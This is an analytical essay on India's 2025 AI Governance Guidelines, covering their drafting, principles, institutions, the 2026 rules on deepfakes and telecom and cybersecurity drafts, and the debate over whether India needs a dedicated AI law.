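# India's AI Governance Guidelines and the Safe and Trusted AI agenda of the 2026 summit

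## Where the Guidelines came from and what they say

The India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines) are a framework of principles and recommendations for how India should govern artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, released them on 5 November 2025. They are not legally binding, because they are neither an act of Parliament nor rules made under one. Companies must still follow the laws that already apply to their business.

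A committee of officials and outside experts wrote MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* as advice, and most of the text consists of things that some ministry, regulator or firm "should" do. On the most contested question, the committee judged that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage", since existing statutes already cover many of the risks. By October 2026, however, the minister was saying that AI's risks warrant a law.

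### Two committees and a central bank

The drafting took about two years. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, the group was meant to develop a regulatory framework specific to India. A subcommittee on governance followed on 9 November 2023. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, headed it, according to a briefing by USISPF (2025), a US-India business forum.

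On 6 January 2025, MeitY published the subcommittee's report, the draft on which the Guidelines were based. It gave the public three weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to 27 February. It received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals.

In July 2025 MeitY formed a new committee to review the submissions and write the final text. Ravindran also chaired this committee, and later co-chaired the working group on Safe and Trusted AI at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma of the technology think tank iSPIRT had also served on the subcommittee, so some of the people weighing objections to the draft had written it. The other members included officials from MeitY and the telecommunications department,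 a partner at a law firm and a policy researcher. The Guidelines list one member, Kalika Bali, as an adviser to IndiaAI, while the launch press release, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), lists her as a researcher at Microsoft.

The principles at the front of the Guidelines come from a different source, the *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and banking regulator. FREE-AI stands for "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence", and the report covers only the financial sector. The RBI set up the committee in December 2024 and published its report on 13 August 2025, a few weeks after MeitY's drafters had started. Four of the committee's eight members (Ravindran, Ghosh, the MeitY official Abhishek Singh and the lawyer Rahul Matthan) also sat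 on MeitY's committee, which probably helps explain how principles for banks became principles for the whole economy in under three months.

### From the draft to the final text

The most visible change from the January draft is that the principles are now borrowed from the RBI. The committee's only stated reason for using the RBI's set is that it was "useful". The subcommittee had originally proposed eight principles based on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. They included "Human-centred values & 'do no harm'" and "digital by design" governance, meaning that technology should do part of the regulator's work (Independent Directors Databank, 2025). The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, objected in its submission that the OECD's principles come from places with better internet access and higher literacy, and that a digital-first approach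 could exclude large numbers of Indians. Neither principle appears under its old name in the final text.

The Guidelines also changed the proposed institutions. The subcommittee wanted an inter-ministerial coordination committee with a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY that would run a database of AI incidents and seek voluntary commitments from industry. The Guidelines keep the coordination committee as the AI Governance Group (AIGG) but drop the secretariat. They assign its advisory and technical work to an expert committee and to the IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI), which MeitY was still considering when the draft came out. They also keep the incident database, as a national system fed by local databases, but do not name a body to run it.

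The subcommittee had wanted a sub-group to suggest measures for the Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000. The Centre for Internet & Society pointed out that the bill had shown no public progress since consultations in 2023. The final committee asked instead for amendments to the 2000 act.

The drafters also came to expect less of technology. Both the draft and the final text favour a techno-legal approach, which means designing a system so that it enforces a legal requirement itself. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) found an assumption in the draft that watermarks, labels and fact-checking tools would be enough. The final text's main example is DEPA, an Indian architecture for sharing personal data through digital consent tokens, which engineers could adapt to training AI models.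 The committee conceded that such privacy tools can make models perform worse, and that DEPA can do little about a model's effects once training is over.

*MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, presented the Guidelines as putting the draft's recommendations into practice. That is fair for the incident database, the voluntary commitments and the coordination across ministries, but less so for the principles, which the committee replaced outright.

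### The seven sutras

The committee calls its principles sutras, after the Sanskrit word for thread. There are seven:

1. **Trust is the Foundation.** Without trust in the technology, the firms that build it and the institutions that supervise it, India will not get AI's benefits at scale.
2. **People First.** Humans should, as far as possible, keep final control over AI systems.
3. **Innovation over Restraint.** Other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
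4. **Fairness and Equity.** Developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
5. **Accountability.** Responsibility should depend on an actor's function, the risk of harm and the due diligence expected.
6. **Understandable by Design.** Users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works, to the extent technically feasible.
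7. **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability.** Systems should minimise harm, withstand shocks, give early warning of anomalies and use resources sparingly.

The sutras have exactly the same titles as the Reserve Bank of India's, but the text beneath them is often looser. Under the RBI's accountability sutra, whoever deploys an AI system remains "fully accountable" for its decisions, however automated it is. MeitY's committee divided responsibility between developers and deployers according to what each does. The RBI's committee also gave humans final authority and the ability to override the machine, which MeitY's committee qualified with "as far as possible". The difference in audience explains some of this. The RBI licenses and inspects the institutions it was addressing, so its committee could insist that a bank compensate a customer for an AI system's error even where the supervisor forgives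 a first offence. MeitY's committee was writing for every developer and deployer in the country, most of whom have no such supervisor.

The sutra "Innovation over Restraint" is narrower than its title suggests. Its key sentence, which the committee took word for word from the RBI, is "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this is a tie-breaker. If two possible rules for a medical AI tool protect patients equally well, the sutra favours the one that restricts developers less. If the lighter rule leaves more patients exposed, other things are not equal, and the sutra does not settle which rule to choose. The word "responsible" narrows it further, since the committee also wanted innovators to reduce potential harm.

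In practice the sutra probably carries more weight than that. Two policies are almost never equal in every other respect, so someone has to judge when they are close enough, and the committee supplied neither a test for this nor a ranking of the sutras for when they conflict. The qualifier is also easy to omit. The Press Information Bureau's summary for the February 2026 summit, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists among its key takeaways that the Guidelines prioritise "innovation over restraint", and gives the condition only in the body of the text. The committee's advice to regulators also favours innovation, since it recommends that they avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary" and choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves the objective.

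The government called "Do No Harm" the framework's core principle in the headline of its 5 November 2025 press release, which also quoted Sood saying that this guiding principle "defines the spirit of the framework". But it is not one of the seven sutras. It was in the January draft, which a subcommittee of Sood's own advisory group wrote. The closest of the seven is the last, under which developers should build in safeguards that "minimise risks of harm", which is a weaker requirement than doing no harm.

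### Four parts, six pillars and a plan without dates

The sutras make up Part 1 of the Guidelines. Part 2 sets out the recommendations under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Part 3 is an action plan, and Part 4 gives short practical guidance to industry and regulators.

The first two pillars are about getting more AI into use. As of August 2025 the government was offering start-ups and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI. The committee wanted to widen access to computing power and data, give small firms tax rebates and loans for adopting AI, and train officials and police.

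Under policy and regulation, the committee called for an urgent review of existing laws to find gaps. For example, it wanted the law against prenatal sex selection checked because AI models that read radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. It also asked for clarity on how the Information Technology Act classifies AI developers and deployers, and suggested that a separate committee on copyright consider an exception for training AI models on protected works.

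Under the risk pillar, the committee sorted the dangers into malicious use, bias, failures of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and threats to national security, with special concern for children and women. It proposed the incident database to learn which of these are harming people in India, and wanted firms to be able to report to it without fear of penalties. Most of the remedies are voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. The government would encourage them with public recognition, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity. For loss of control, the committee recommended human review at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for a person to step in, as in high-speed trading.

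The committee favoured graded liability, in which an actor's responsibility varies with its function, the level of risk and the care taken. Although the document's tone is voluntary, some of its recommendations use firmer language, such as imposing proportionate obligations along the AI value chain (developers, deployers and users) and mandating channels for complaints. The committee also expected that some voluntary measures might become compulsory as the industry matures.

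The action plan sorts the work into three stages:

| Stage | Main items |
|---|---|
| Short term | Set up the AIGG and its expert committee; develop an Indian risk framework; analyse gaps in the law and suggest amendments; adopt voluntary measures; develop clear liability rules |
| Medium term | Publish common standards; put the incident database into operation; amend laws where needed; pilot regulatory sandboxes |
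| Long term | Review the framework; adopt new laws for emerging risks and capabilities; expand diplomacy on AI; plan for future scenarios |

The committee did not rule out new AI legislation, but it placed legislation last and put no dates on any of the stages. The only time frame is in the accountability section, where MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance with the voluntary measures in the next 9 to 12 months. Counted from the release, that period ended in early November 2026. AZB & Partners told readers that MeitY "will" publish the schedule, which overstates the text.

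### Who would do the work

The committee saw no single regulator for emerging technologies in India and did not propose to create one. It proposed coordination instead, with the AIGG at the top, a "small, permanent and effective" body that would set overall AI policy across ministries. (The body reported as formed in April 2026 has a different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group.) The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it. The suggested members, which the committee called illustrative, are:

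- the ministries of electronics and IT, home affairs and external affairs, and the departments of science and telecommunications;
- regulators and similar bodies, among them the RBI, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board;
- NITI Aayog and the Principal Scientific Adviser's own office.

The list names fourteen institutions and adds "etc." after the regulators, so the group is not obviously small. All of them are public bodies. According to a news account carried by SFIT Library (2025), the January draft would also have included members from industry and academia.

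The AIGG would coordinate policy, oversee national AI initiatives, study new risks and gaps in the law, and issue guidelines to hold firms to existing laws. The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), a small group of outside experts, would brief the AIGG on new AI capabilities, regulatory gaps, developments abroad and India's AI diplomacy. MeitY would appoint its members from fields such as machine learning, law, public administration and national security.

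The AISI already existed when the Guidelines came out. The committee wanted it to test AI systems for risks, draft standards, advise regulators and firms, run training, and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It would have no enforcement powers.

Existing ministries and sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement. In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) repeated this and denied that the Guidelines allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems. If a bank's lending model broke the rules, the RBI would act under its existing powers, and the AIGG would keep the various regulators' policies consistent with one another.

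## The case for existing law and voluntary measures

Opponents of a separate AI law argue that most harm depends on how people use AI. The same language model can answer a bank's customers or summarise a patient's notes, and a mistake has different consequences in each case. MeitY's committee therefore wanted India to govern applications through the regulators that already oversee them, rather than regulate the underlying technology. The RBI, for example, already knows how lending goes wrong and can inspect lenders. A new AI regulator would have to learn banking, medicine and telecoms, and the committee acknowledged that India's regulators already have limited capacity.

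The committee also wanted regulators to act on evidence of harm in India, giving priority to "real and present harm" and to threats to life, livelihood or well-being. One reason is that compliance costs a firm money whether or not the harm ever happens, and a small firm has fewer sales to spread that cost over. The committee found that telecoms, media, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing were adopting AI quickly, while farming, education, health care and public services lagged. If compliance costs stop a start-up from building a voice assistant for farmers in a local language, nobody will file a complaint, but those farmers still lose a service they could have used.

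Finally, the approach is easier to correct than a new statute. Parliament can amend an existing act where a gap appears, and regulators can see how voluntary standards work in practice before making the good ones compulsory. The committee noted that AI agents, which act with little supervision, may force governments to rethink their approach. A general AI law drafted in 2025 might have fixed its definitions too early.

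This argument is good when harms are frequent and visible, as with fraud, but weaker when they are rare and severe, because the first clear evidence may be a disaster. The committee seems to have partly accepted this, since it wanted human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure without waiting for an accident in India. The argument also depends on regulators enforcing the law promptly, which the committee treated as a condition of the whole approach.

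An AI law also need not impose heavy obligations. The committee surveyed thirteen jurisdictions and found that several, including the United Kingdom and Singapore, work through existing regulators or voluntary frameworks. Japan, also in the survey, passed an AI law in May 2025 but kept its guidelines non-binding.

The government made the same case in Parliament on 19 December 2025, when Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". He also said the Guidelines create no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits or appeals, according to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

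A non-binding document cannot forbid anything, so the assurance holds only where another law restricts the system, as one does for a bank's credit model. For software that screens job applicants, the committee listed statutes that protect disabled people, transgender people and members of disadvantaged castes. These statutes let a victim complain afterwards, but they do not require an employer to test the software before using it.

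### What existing law does about a deepfake

The committee gives deepfake impersonation as its example of an AI harm that existing law covers. Suppose a fraudster uses an AI tool to make a video of a well-known doctor recommending a fake diabetes cure, posts it on a large social network and takes payments from viewers. The main offences are in the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) and the criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 (BNS).

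| Provision | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| IT Act, section 66D | Cheating by personation, using a computer or communication device | Three years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees |
| BNS, section 319(2) | Cheating by pretending to be someone else | Five years in prison, a fine, or both |
| BNS, section 336(3) | Making a false electronic record in order to cheat | Seven years in prison and a fine |
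| BNS, section 356 | Defamation | Two years in prison, a fine, both, or community service |

All four apply to the fraudster. For forgery, the committee cited the first two subsections of section 336, but the third covers forging a record in order to cheat. If the video had been sexual, the committee would have added the BNS sections on obscenity.

The viewers who paid are the victims of the cheating, and the doctor is the victim of the defamation. A court that convicts the fraudster can order compensation, and the doctor can also sue for damages or an injunction. But the doctor needs the video taken down on the first day, and both routes are slow. The criminal one also requires the police to find the fraudster.

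Section 79 of the IT Act makes a social network immune for what its users post if it meets certain conditions, including due diligence. The section protects intermediaries, meaning services that store or transmit material for others. The company behind the AI tool is in a less certain position, because the committee thought this immunity would probably not cover many systems that generate or modify content. Even if the company has no immunity, the doctor would still have to show that the company itself broke a law, and it neither chose the doctor's face nor took the viewers' money.

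### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

MeitY tightened the platforms' duties three months after it released the Guidelines. On 10 February 2026 it notified the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026, which took effect on 20 February. They cover audio and visual material created or altered by computer so that it seems real and could pass for an actual person or event. They exempt routine editing done in good faith.

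The duties depend on the service:

- An intermediary that offers a tool for making such material must use reasonable technical measures to stop unlawful uses, including deceptive impersonation. It must label the rest prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool.
- A social network with more than five million registered users in India must ask users to declare synthetic material, check the declarations by technical means, and label what it confirms as synthetic.
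- Any intermediary must remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. The limit used to be 36 hours.
- When a person complains of an intimate image or an impersonation, the intermediary must act within two hours, down from 24. For most other complaints it has seven days, down from 15.

In the example, the doctor complains to the social network, which has two hours to take the video down. If it refuses, the doctor can appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee or go to court. A network that ignores the rules can lose its immunity under section 79.

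These binding rules support the committee's case for relying on existing law, since MeitY used its powers under the IT Act of 2000 to address a new harm without asking Parliament for an AI law. But they do not support trying voluntary measures first, because MeitY went straight to compulsory duties. It had published a draft of the rules on 22 October 2025, two weeks before releasing the Guidelines, and the rules do not cite the Guidelines.

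They also have limits. The committee had warned that malicious users can get around watermarks, and a fraudster who runs an open model on a home computer will not label the result. The duties on AI tools apply only where an intermediary offers the tool, so the maker of a stand-alone generator could argue that it is not an intermediary. The short deadlines will probably also lead platforms to remove some lawful parody, since two hours is not long to judge a complaint.

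### Getting firms to act without a legal duty

Where no binding rule applies, the committee relied on voluntary measures, but recognised that firms need a reason to adopt them. As incentives, it suggested official recognition, technical help and directing venture capital to firms that innovate responsibly, though it did not explain who would direct the capital. The measures would vary with risk. A low-risk product might need only a transparency report and a way to complain, while one used in health or finance would need more.

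Transparency reports are meant to put outside pressure on firms. A firm would publish the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make its system misbehave), its impact assessments, and the steps it took to reduce risk. It could give sensitive details to regulators in confidence. Competitors and civil society groups could then point out broken promises, and parliamentary committees could question the firm. But a firm with bad results can decide not to publish them.

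The committee also suggested that firms write their voluntary commitments into their terms of service. This could give the commitments some legal force, because a customer could then sue for breach of contract. The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 might also help, since the committee cited it as a law against misleading claims about an AI service's reliability.

Grievance channels should let individuals harmed by an AI system complain in their own language, without fear of retaliation, and get a response in a reasonable time. Firms should also use the complaints to improve their products.

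The committee wanted to keep these channels separate from the incident database, which has a different purpose. Sector regulators or other authorised bodies would keep the local databases in a common format, so that the national system could query them all at once. For example, several hospitals might each notice that a diagnostic tool has misread a few scans. No single hospital would have enough cases to see a pattern, but a national query might show that the errors all involve one type of scanner. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, had already drafted a format for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure.

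Firms will not report much if their reports can be used against them, but the committee did not specify what its proposed protection from penalties covers. If it covers the underlying violation, a firm could escape punishment by reporting itself. If it covers only the act of reporting, the firm's lawyers may well advise it not to report.

Graded liability would apply once harm has occurred. In the hospital example, a developer that knew about the fault and hid it would bear more responsibility than one that tested carefully and missed it. A hospital that ignored the developer's warnings would bear more responsibility than one that had a radiologist check every result. The committee did not say how to weigh the factors that determine responsibility, and it left the detailed liability rules for later. Until someone writes those rules, courts have to apply ordinary law.

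A firm in a sandbox would get legal immunity, and in return it would have to publish what it tested, which guardrails it used and what risks it saw. The committee wanted pilots in high-risk fields, where regulators have the most to learn but a failed test could also do the most damage.

### DEPA and its handbook

The techno-legal approach relies less on a firm's goodwill. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which began in finance. A customer applying for a loan can issue a consent token that lets the lender see only certain bank records. The committee hoped that a version for AI training would let auditors check how developers use personal data.

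On 30 October 2026, MeitY unveiled a handbook for DEPA for AI Training, with a design that differs from the one the committee outlined. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), individual consent stays with the older financial system, now called DEPA Inference. The training version handles bulk data without names or other direct identifiers, and permission comes from machine-readable contracts.

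A hospital, for instance, could offer a collection of scans through a data exchange platform, under a contract setting out what a developer may do with them. The developer would send its model to train in a secure computing environment, without receiving the scans. At the handbook's launch, Principal Scientific Adviser Ajay Kumar Sood described this as the model travelling to the data, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). The system would also record where the data came from and how developers used it.

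The last safeguard is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise during training. It aims to produce almost the same model whether or not the data contain any one patient's scan, so that nobody can work backwards from the model to the patient. The handbook describes this as necessary because people can often be re-identified after their names have been removed. More noise protects patients better but makes the model less accurate, the loss of performance the committee had conceded.

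The handbook's estimate that the framework could add $500 billion of AI-driven value to India's GDP by 2030 deserves some caution. MeitY prepared the handbook with iSPIRT, whose co-founder Sharad Sharma sat on the Guidelines committee. The framework is still a draft, and no hospital or developer has to use it. Patients do not approve each use of their data, so they have to trust the hospital's contract and the privacy technology.

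Even if all of this works, a model trained securely on city patients' scans could still misdiagnose villagers. The committee therefore wanted other measures alongside DEPA, including audits for bias and sector rules for high-risk uses.

### What the telecom and cybersecurity agencies did

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) proposed rules of that kind on the day MeitY unveiled the handbook. It said its draft guidelines were meant to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the India AI Governance Guidelines in telecoms, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). The draft is not yet binding. TRAI asked for comments by 27 November 2026 and set no date for a final decision.

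The proposed duties are fairly demanding. According to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026), each operator would need a board-approved AI policy, a safety committee under a senior executive, and a designated officer to approve every AI system before use. Operators would sort their systems into high, medium and low risk. In *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, Kumar (2026) gave the example of network traffic-management software, which could count as high-risk because one wrong decision might cut off mobile service in an area. A chatbot for routine questions might rank lower.

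Much of this follows the committee's advice. The approval comes from inside the company, so TRAI would not license AI. TRAI also proposed one central database for AI incidents and another for harm to users, which matches the committee's separation of incidents from grievances. TRAI went further than the committee in two respects. Operators would have to report critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI, though Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* noted that TRAI had not yet specified how quickly. They would also be responsible for the results of AI they buy from a vendor, which is closer to the RBI's "fully accountable" standard than to the committee's division of responsibility by function.

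TRAI's earlier recommendations went beyond guidelines. According to Legal 500's summary, they called for an independent statutory authority for AI and legally binding duties on high-risk uses that directly affect people. The 2026 draft may reflect the limits of TRAI's present powers more than its view of what India needs.

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, issued cross-sector guidelines for AI security audits on 4 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), organisations must classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on factors such as its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and whether they could recover from an incident. Audits become deeper, more frequent and more independent as the risk tier rises. They cover nine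 areas, including data quality, bias and explainability. Organisations must also report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours and keep logs for 180 days.

It is unclear how much of this is binding. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) pointed out that the document does not state its legal basis, when it applies or what happens to an organisation that ignores it. The six-hour and 180-day limits bind firms anyway, because CERT-In had already imposed them for cybersecurity incidents in its 2022 directions under the IT Act, which the committee listed among the laws that cover AI systems. The force of the four tiers and nine audit areas remains uncertain, as does any link between the document and the Guidelines. CERT-In says that AI governance "cannot be addressed solely through ethical principles or conventional cybersecurity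 controls", a less trusting position than the committee's.

The overlap could become a practical problem. If TRAI adopts its draft, a telecom operator whose AI system is hacked might have to tell CERT-In within six hours, report to TRAI on a separate timetable, and decide whether to volunteer the same facts to a national database under a promise of no penalties. Small firms may find CERT-In's approach hardest because it gives them no exemptions or lower standards for high-risk and critical systems. The committee had hoped to spare them that kind of cost by relying on existing regulators.

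## The case for a dedicated AI law and the government's change of position

Banks and telecom operators have regulators that can turn the committee's advice into rules. Critics of the Guidelines worry more about people no such regulator protects, such as job applicants and families on welfare. They also doubt that firms will keep voluntary promises, and they object to a ministry writing AI rules that Parliament never votes on. Within a year of releasing the Guidelines, the government itself promised a law, though it gave few reasons.

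### A hiring tool and four statutes

Suppose a private company screens job applications with software trained on its past hiring decisions. The company has rarely hired Dalits, members of the castes that Hindu society once treated as untouchable and that Indian law calls Scheduled Castes. The software has no data on applicants' caste, but it learns that people with certain surnames, or from certain villages and colleges, were seldom hired. It ranks such applicants low, and a qualified Dalit applicant gets a one-line rejection.

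MeitY's committee listed four statutes for discrimination by AI recruitment tools:

| Statute | Whom it protects | What it covers in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 | Disabled people | Discrimination because of disability, unless it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim; the section specifically on employment binds only government bodies |
| Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 | Transgender people | Discrimination in recruitment by public and private employers |
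| Code on Wages, 2019 | Women and men | Sex discrimination in pay, and in recruitment for the same or similar work |
| Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989 | Scheduled Castes and Tribes | The crimes of keeping a member out of a job open to others and of imposing an economic boycott |

Only the last of the four statutes deals with caste. It is a criminal statute aimed at violence, humiliation and deliberate exclusion, and a prosecutor would probably struggle to use it here because nobody at the company decided to reject Dalits. A company that discovered the pattern and kept using the tool would be easier to prosecute. The Constitution guarantees equal opportunity in public jobs, but India has no general statute against discrimination by private employers. If the software marked down Muslims or applicants over fifty, none of the four would cover it.

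The applicant also has no evidence, because the rejection does not mention software and one person cannot see how the tool ranked everyone else. Giridhar and Singh, of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, warned in *From Brussels to New Delhi* that people subject to such systems can be left without recourse. They want India to set standards of transparency, explainability and accuracy for all AI models. An article in The Sunday Guardian proposed a more specific duty. Systems used for employment screening, credit, welfare and similar decisions would have to record their main inputs, outputs and model versions so that a court could reconstruct a decision. With such a log, the applicant's lawyer could ask an expert to rerun the same application under a different surname.

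SCC Online's *Human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026) makes the broader complaint that the committee gave "little to no explanation" for relying on statutes written for conventional software, which does what its code specifies. This is unfair to the document as a whole, since the committee did cite flexibility, cost and the limited capacity of regulators. The complaint does apply to the hiring example, because the committee's annex names the four acts beside the harm but does not identify any section that would apply.

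The committee's defenders can reply that it called the list illustrative, asked for an urgent review of gaps, and accepted that new rights or obligations might be needed where existing rules fail. Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025), published two days after the Guidelines, similarly argued that the Guidelines' results would show whether India needs a dedicated bill.

They can also reply that the gap has little to do with AI, since a human recruiter who dislikes the same surnames is just as hard to catch and a law about software would not apply to that recruiter. This is right about what the law prohibits but less so about proof, because an auditor can run ten thousand invented applications through a program and compare the results, which nobody can do with a recruiter's judgement. A duty to log and test would therefore give applicants help that has no real equivalent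 for human decisions, and this is probably the best argument for a rule specific to AI. Parliament could still put that rule into labour law and keep the rest of the committee's approach.

### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

The critics have an easier case on the IT Act, because the committee agreed that the act needs amending. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local shopkeeper has a conviction for fraud. Section 79 could protect a search engine that linked to a web page containing the same claim, because someone else wrote the page, but the chatbot composed the claim itself. The immunity covers only third-party information, and the committee noted that an intermediary must not modify what it passes on.

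However, the act defines an intermediary broadly. The definition includes anyone who provides "any service with respect to" another person's electronic record, so it extends even to cyber cafes. A user's prompt is arguably such a record, so a chatbot company could be an intermediary when it handles the prompt and still have no immunity for the answer. The harder cases lie in between, such as an AI summary of several web pages, or an image tool that makes exactly the edit a user asked for.

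Intermediary status brings duties as well as protection, since MeitY's February 2026 rules on synthetic content bind only intermediaries. An AI company therefore has a reason to claim the status when someone sues it and to deny it when MeitY asks about labelling synthetic content.

According to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked in Parliament's July and August 2026 session whether generative AI services and chatbots qualify as intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that this depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply, and that the Information Technology Act is technology-neutral. That is a reasonable defence of a broad statute, because courts can apply it to products that nobody foresaw in 2000. But until a court rules, people who offer or use these services won't know whether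 the services qualify.

Indian court rulings on AI offer mixed lessons for both sides of the debate over a dedicated law. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI in its copyright case against OpenAI. It found at this preliminary stage that the fair-dealing exception in copyright law covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. The committee, which included a technology lawyer, had read the exception more narrowly and thought it might not cover many kinds of modern AI training. The court was therefore able to apply an old statute to AI, but its finding was not the one the committee had expected.

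On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of Nitin Gadkari, a cabinet minister. Nadkarni reported that the court also asked why platforms had no effective process for handling clearly abusive material, forcing victims to go to court. The two-hour deadline for impersonation complaints had been in force since February.

Targeted amendments, the committee's alternative to a new law, have also been slow. The committee left copyright to a separate panel that the industry department, DPIIT, had set up in April 2025. The panel finished its first working paper that December, and DPIIT extended the public consultation to 6 February 2026, as BestMediaInfo's *DPIIT pushes deadline for AI and copyright feedback to February 6* reported. Members said the panel had promised a second paper within two months of the first. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright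 committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), the panel had not prepared it by early October.

### Enforcing a voluntary promise

The committee conceded that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", and counted on pressure from competitors, civil society and regulators instead. Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, found the document "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions". Sinha objected that the committee blamed slow and unpredictable enforcement of existing laws, then merely urged regulators to be vigilant. This is a little harsh, since the committee also asked for a master circular listing the laws that apply to AI, and for guidance notes from bodies such as the AISI. However, a circular would only clarify the law for firms, and regulators would still have no more inspectors to enforce it.

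Sinha also noted that MeitY had set firm rules for deepfakes, which worry politicians, while the committee avoided addressing facial recognition in public services.

Tech Policy Press' *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* cited a 2024 assessment by MIT Technology Review of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. The assessment found that companies had done more red-teaming and watermarking, but had done badly on consumer protection, the use of personal data without consent, and environmental impact. The article concluded that voluntary commitments might work in India under certain conditions, the first of which is a competitive market where customers can leave a careless firm.

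Competition does not help the rejected Dalit applicant, because the software company's customer is the employer, who may be quite satisfied. The other source of pressure, the sector regulator, is also missing. The committee's illustrative table of responsible institutions includes regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health, and the ministries of agriculture and education, but not the labour ministry.

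The committee answered that voluntary compliance is only "a first step", after which binding enforcement may be necessary. The schedule for compliance is therefore important, because firms would have learned from it when the first step ended. The 9 to 12 months the committee suggested for it have passed, and MeitY does not appear to have published one. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) and EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) both summarised the Guidelines in October, and neither mentioned a schedule. Two news reports are thin evidence, but the ministry would have had good reason to announce a schedule if it had one ready. Mint had defended the Guidelines as a test of whether companies would comply, but it is hard to say when a company has failed that test without a deadline.

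### Rules without a vote

In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) objects on constitutional grounds to governing AI through the IT Act. A single ministry writes the rules and Parliament never votes on them, which makes them "easy to issue and just as easy to reverse".

Pattanaik's example is an advisory that MeitY issued on 1 March 2024. It told platforms to get the government's permission before offering Indian users untested or unreliable AI models, including large language models. MeitY dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after an industry outcry. As IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* pointed out, advisories are not binding rules in Indian law, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored this one.

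The episode is better evidence against advisories than against rules. The government must lay rules made under the IT Act before Parliament, where the two houses can together change or cancel them, but it need not do this with an advisory. MeitY also published its synthetic-content rules as a draft almost four months before they took effect. However, the Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), a digital-rights group in Delhi, complained that the 20 days MeitY first allowed for consultation on the January 2025 draft of the Guidelines were far too short.

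A dedicated law might change less than Pattanaik hopes, because Parliament usually leaves the details to a ministry. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the act was still not in force when the committee reported more than two years later, because MeitY had not issued the final rules. An AI act could easily be delayed in the same way. But it would at least settle in public which powers the ministry has, and a minister could not repeal it within a fortnight.

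### Samagra Vedika and the state's own systems

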